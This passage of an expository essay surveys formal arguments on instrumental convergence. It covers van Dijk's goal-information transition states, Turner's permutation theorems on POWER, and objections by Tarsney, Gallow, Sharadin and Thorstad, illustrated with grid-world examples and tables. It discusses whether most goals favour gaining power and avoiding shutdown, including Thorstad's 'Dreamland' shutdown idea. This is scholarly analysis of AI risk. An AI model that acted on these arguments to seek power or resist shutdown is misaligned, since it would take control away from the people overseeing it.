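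H also couldn't adapt to A, because its policies were frozen. A human who could learn or negotiate might partly overcome this disadvantage. The agents maximised their own rewards, not POWER, so the correlations show that their interests conflicted but don't measure how often they acted against each other.

Van Dijk leaves extending goal information to several agents for future work. He suggests studying how an agent would balance limiting the information it processes against dealing with others, since hiding its goal might help against a rival but hinder cooperation. He also suggests that one agent might change its surroundings to reduce the information it has to process, and another might then learn from the change. With one key and two agents, such a model would also have to include what each agent knows about the other's need for the key, which can't be determined from either agent's information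 about its own goal.

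## What counts as most goals

A convergent subgoal helps with most goals, so whether a place is one depends on which goals are counted and how they are weighted, and can change even if the environment doesn't. If Z has 90% of the probability in the gate example and E1 to E8 share the other 10% equally, the gate is still the best choice for eight of the nine goals. But only one agent in ten has any of those eight goals, so only one in ten reaches H. An agent that reaches H still needs 3 bits to choose its exit, but averaged over all runs, H contributes only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 bits.

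A limit on goal information now favours the side path. When β is below ln 9, an agent takes the side path even if its goal is E3.

"Most goals" could mean most entries on a list of goals, or goals that together have most of the probability. The number of entries depends on how someone wrote the list, since "get to any exit behind the gate" could be one entry or eight, one for each exit. Weighting goals by probability avoids this problem, but only if we know the probabilities.

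### Reaching a state and avoiding one

In van Dijk's grid worlds, a goal is usually a cell to reach. Other reward functions can reverse the result even when all goals are equally likely. Suppose each of the nine goals is to avoid one end state, so that every other end state earns 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent whose goal is to avoid E3 takes the side path, because Z earns as much per step as any other end state and is closer. Only an agent whose goal is to avoid Z goes through the gate, and all exits are equally good for it.

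The table compares five goal distributions, all with γ at 0.9. In the third row, the eight goals other than E1 share the remaining 10% equally. In the last row, each end state has its own random reward between 0 and 1.

| Goals | Agents that reach H | New information at S (bits) | New information at H, if reached | H's average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one end state, all equally likely | 89% | 0.503 | 3 | 2.67 |
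| Reach one end state, 90% on Z | 10% | 0.469 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Reach one end state, 90% on E1 | 99% | 0.097 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Avoid one end state, all equally likely | 11% | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Random reward in each end state | 80% | 0.722 | 3 | 2.40 |

With random rewards there are infinitely many possible goals, so the entropy of the goal is no longer finite. An agent's run still reveals only which of the nine end states it chose, so it gives at most 3.17 bits of information about the goal.

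The difference matters more in a grid of rooms. If every cell has its own random reward, the best cell in a room of 99 cells gives a reward of 0.99 per step on average. A perfect cell in another room would add only 0.01 per step, or at most 0.1 in total when γ is 0.9, while one extra step through an average cell would lose about 0.49. Many agents with this γ would settle near where they started and never use a doorway. Agents with γ close to 1 would head for the best cell in the whole grid, which is equally likely to be anywhere, so many of them would have to pass through doorways.

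### Counting permutations

Turner and colleagues define "most" without choosing one distribution. They start with any reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and consider every way of rearranging those numbers among the states. They call the resulting set of reward functions the *orbit* of the original. For example, the orbit of "1 in Z and 0 everywhere else" contains every goal of reaching a single state.

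They count an action as better for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative. The proof pairs reward functions within an orbit. Suppose the right branch of a fork contains a copy of the left branch, and some reward function favours going left. Swapping the rewards of the left states with those of their counterparts on the right produces a reward function that favours going right. Each member of the orbit that favours left therefore has its own match that favours right, and there may be other members that favour right too.

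Counting a majority within each orbit requires no assumption about which orbits are likely, but it gives every member of an orbit equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

The count also depends on which states' rewards can be swapped. Take the goal of avoiding E3, with rewards of 1 in the other eight end states and 0 in E3, S and H. If only the end states' rewards can be swapped, the side path is better in eight of the nine arrangements when γ is 0.9. If all eleven states' rewards can be swapped, as in the formal definition, there are 165 arrangements. The gate is better in 45, the side path is better in 36, and the two tie in 84. The side path is better in some arrangements only because it is shorter. If the agent maximises its average reward instead, the delay doesn't matter and the side path is never better.

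### An equivalent for goal information

Turner and colleagues' results apply even to a single known reward function, because they are about most of its permutations. Goal information is always zero for a single known goal, since there is nothing to find out. An equivalent theorem for goal information would therefore have to permute whole goal distributions, keeping the same probabilities but reassigning them among the goals. It would then have to prove that, for most of these permutations, more than half of agents pass through a transition state and that this state requires more new goal information than the states around it.

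In the gate example, when each goal is to reach an end state, a short argument comes close to both. H's visit share is 1 minus the probability of Z. At most one of the nine goals can have a probability above one half, so at least eight of the nine probabilities that Z could receive give H a visit share of at least one half.

To compare the information needed at S and H, let Z have probability p, and suppose at least two goals behind the gate are each at least as likely as Z. At S, the agent only needs to know whether its goal is Z, and the answer is yes with probability p. At H, it must at least distinguish one of those two goals from the rest, and both answers have probability at least p. A yes-or-no question is more uncertain when its answers are closer to equally likely, so H requires at least as much new information as S. This argument covers at least seven of the nine cases.

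These results don't extend to every transition state. In the forked layout, where each of two hubs has four of the eight goals behind it, swapping the probabilities of the goals on the two sides turns any case where most agents use the left hub into one where most use the right. A general theorem would therefore need a condition on the layout, much as the existing theorems require one set of options to contain a copy of another. It isn't clear that anyone has attempted a general proof for goal information. The existing theorems are about POWER and optimality, and van Dijk's thesis predates the permutation argument by years.

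### From unknown goals to predictions

Counting goals is one step in a longer argument about agents whose goals we don't know:

1. An agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, a claim that Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis.
2. If we don't know an agent's goals, we should therefore treat them as if someone had drawn them at random.
3. Most goals drawn this way favour certain means, such as gaining power.
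4. The agent will therefore probably pursue those means.

Tarsney partly defends the claim that most random goals favour power. His agents make a series of choices that end in one of finitely many outcomes, and they maximise expected utility. He requires the distribution of their utility functions to treat all outcomes alike, to leave no range of utility functions with zero probability, and to give zero probability to agents that don't care which outcome occurs. He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. A way of ranking positions is

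- *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one;
- *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one;
- *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1.

Each definition must hold for every distribution that meets his conditions.

Tarsney compares positions by the set of lotteries over outcomes that the agent could bring about from each. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, ranking it higher is strictly convergent. If it extends the set in every direction, as extra money or energy might, ranking it higher is absolutely convergent. The first result gives some support to the idea that survival is convergent, because a surviving agent could usually do nothing and so bring about the same outcome as if it had died. Free information can't reduce an agent's options,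 because the agent can ignore it.

Real choices usually close off some options and open others, as at S. The gate leads to eight end states and the side path to a ninth, so neither set includes the other. The gate's set includes a copy of the side path's, with Z relabelled as E1, but Tarsney proves only weak convergence in general for rankings based on such copies. In this layout, if time doesn't matter and no end states tie for best, a randomly chosen agent takes the gate 89% of the time. If eight of the nine tie for best and the agent tosses a coin between equally good actions, it takes the gate 56% of the time.

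### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict choices without more information about the agents' goals. Suppose there are nine outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other eight equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/11 and leave the others at 1/11 each.

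An agent that is easy to please, with eight outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, prefers to rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.91. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and eight worth 0, prefers to raise the probability of the good outcome, which gives it 0.27 instead of 0.125. Which type of control most agents want therefore depends on how many there are of each kind of agent.

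Goal information has this problem too. It assigns a number to every state, but the number depends on the goal distribution. If all agents are hard to please and each outcome is equally likely to be the good one, choosing which outcome to favour takes 3.17 bits, and choosing which to rule out takes only 0.17. If all agents are easy to please, the figures are reversed.

According to Tarsney, power predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power serves nearly every goal better than a position with little control, so the incompleteness of the ranking matters less. He expects power to predict behaviour less well in a world where many agents compete and seeking power is risky. An information peak doesn't show which case applies, since an agent may need a full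 bit of information about its goal even to choose between actions that hardly work.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion about random goals. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws the strength of her desire for each possible world independently, from distributions that have the same mean and are symmetric around it. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, whatever their consequences.

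Suppose an agent that goes through the gate lands in one of the eight exits at random. Under Gallow's distribution, the gate is better than the side path exactly half the time. The gate is better for eight of the nine original goals, since a one in eight chance of reaching E3, for example, is better than none. If each goal is instead to avoid a different end state, the side path is better for eight of the nine. All three distributions treat the end states alike, so treating them alike isn't enough to determine which route is better for most goals.

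If the agent can choose its exit, the gate gives it the best of eight worlds instead of a random one. Gallow accepts this kind of bias, towards choices that allow more choices later, but doesn't think it amounts to a bias towards survival, resources or power. An agent can gain more choices without gaining any of these.

Gallow finds two other biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. These acts have more extreme expected utilities, so they are more often the best of several options. Improving one's own reasoning may leave more to chance, since an agent can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. The second bias is towards preserving one's desires, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. Van Dijk's model can't help settle that dispute, because its agents can't change their goals.

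Random desires cause more trouble for the information-based argument than for the argument from options. Gallow's possible worlds usually include which act Sia chose, so she can care about the act itself. A one-off choice between two acts then always requires 1 bit of goal information. With three acts, each is best at least 25% of the time, so the choice requires at least 1.5 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58. Nearly every such choice would look like a transition state. Even the junction P, where two identical passages lead to H, could require 1 bit if half the agents preferred the left passage and half the right. Peaks in goal information are therefore meaningful only if most goals don't depend on most details.

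### What it means to help with a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions what it means for an action to help with, or promote, a goal. The general idea is older than the debate about AI. John Rawls argued that people would want certain "primary goods" whatever their idea of a good life, and used this to defend principles of justice. Bostrom draws a more worrying conclusion, which Sharadin reconstructs in three steps:

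1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have.
3. Such an agent therefore has an instrumental reason to acquire them, almost whatever its goals.

Sharadin accepts the first step and argues that the second needs an account of promotion. On one natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Suppose an academic called Artie has a 95% chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes occasionally and almost none if he never publishes. He is already likely to publish regularly, so his overall chance is 91%. Publishing occasionally would lower his chance compared with this 91%, but raise it compared with never publishing.

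The gate example has the same difficulty. An optimal agent at S with goal E3 is already certain to succeed, so going through the gate doesn't raise its chances. Sharadin's preferred version of the probability account compares two actions directly. On this version, going through the gate *rather than taking the side path* promotes E3, but if there were two identical gates, using the first rather than the second would not promote it.

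Sharadin argues that this comparison undermines the step about extreme resources, and that accounts based on how well an action fits a goal don't support it either. In the mine example, where items cost from one to eight coins, digging up eight coins rather than none promotes all eight goals, but digging up eight rather than four promotes only half of them. Convergence is still possible, but a claim of convergence must specify the alternative.

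Van Dijk's calculation compares what agents with different goals do. It needs no account of promotion, so the objection doesn't affect it. The objection does affect the further claim that a transition state is a subgoal that *helps* with most goals. The lost-value condition gives one answer to the question by comparing the transition state with the best route around it.

### Possible agents and actual agents

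Thorstad objects to inferring what an agent will do from what most goals favour. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives another value function in the same orbit, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Listing more crimes he could commit increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. He thinks the same could be true of an artificial agent that has learned its values through reasonable training.

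How far this applies depends on how reliably training produces the intended goals. Thorstad reports asking the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It replied that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up its research. This is some evidence that the model understands the instruction, but weak evidence about what a trained agent would do.

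Whether the objection applies to goal information depends on what p(g) means. In van Dijk's kitchen example, the same person sometimes wants tea and sometimes a sandwich. There, p(g) can describe how often one agent has each goal, and under that reading the objection does not apply. It does apply if p(g) describes our uncertainty about a single agent's fixed goal, because that agent may always want Z, however many other agents we can imagine going through the gate.

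Thorstad argues that theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown also fail to show that agents would permanently disempower humanity. Van Dijk and Polani's information-based argument is even further from showing this, and they don't suggest that it does. The 3 bits at H measure how much the agent must know about its goal, not how much harm it would do in reaching it.

Thorstad's remaining objection concerns how the model describes shutdown. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough to contain copies of the agent's other options, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept the result, designers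 have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally, they abandon the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

We can test this by splitting Z into 16 end states. If each has its own random reward and γ is near 1, the chance that the gate is optimal falls from 8/9 to 1/3. With the original nine goals, nothing important changes. An agent that wants Z can end in any of the 16 states, so it needs no goal information to choose among them, and the gate is still best for the other eight goals. Goal information therefore avoids the Dreamland problem once someone has chosen the goals. If they counted the 16 states as separate goals, with all 24 goals equally likely, H's visit share would fall to 33%.

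### Describing the same choice differently

Goal information is more sensitive than POWER to how the model divides up actions. Suppose the eight-way choice at H is split into three left-or-right choices, the first at H and the others at two later junctions. The agent still needs 3 bits of goal information in total, but it needs only 1 bit at H, the same as at each later junction. With uniform random rewards on the end states, POWER at H stays at 8/9 when the discount rate is near 1, because the agent can still reach the same eight end states and the extra steps have little effect.

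An uneven division can also move the highest peak. Suppose the exits lie along a corridor that starts at H, and at each junction the agent either takes the next exit or walks on. Only one goal in eight requires the first exit, so at H the agent needs 0.54 bits, barely more than at S. It needs more new information at each junction, up to 1 bit at the last one, where only two exits remain. The highest peak is therefore at a state that only two of the nine goals share.

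| Description of the choice behind the gate | New information at H (bits) | Highest peak behind the gate | Visit share at that peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-way choice | 3 | 3 bits, at H | 89% |
| Three two-way choices | 1 | 1 bit, at every junction | 89%, 44% or 22% |
| Exits along a corridor | 0.54 | 1 bit, at the last junction | 22% |

Merging choices can remove the peak. If the agent told a taxi driver at S where to go, it would use all 3.17 bits there and none at H. Eight of the nine routes would still pass through H, so H's visit share would be 89%, as before.
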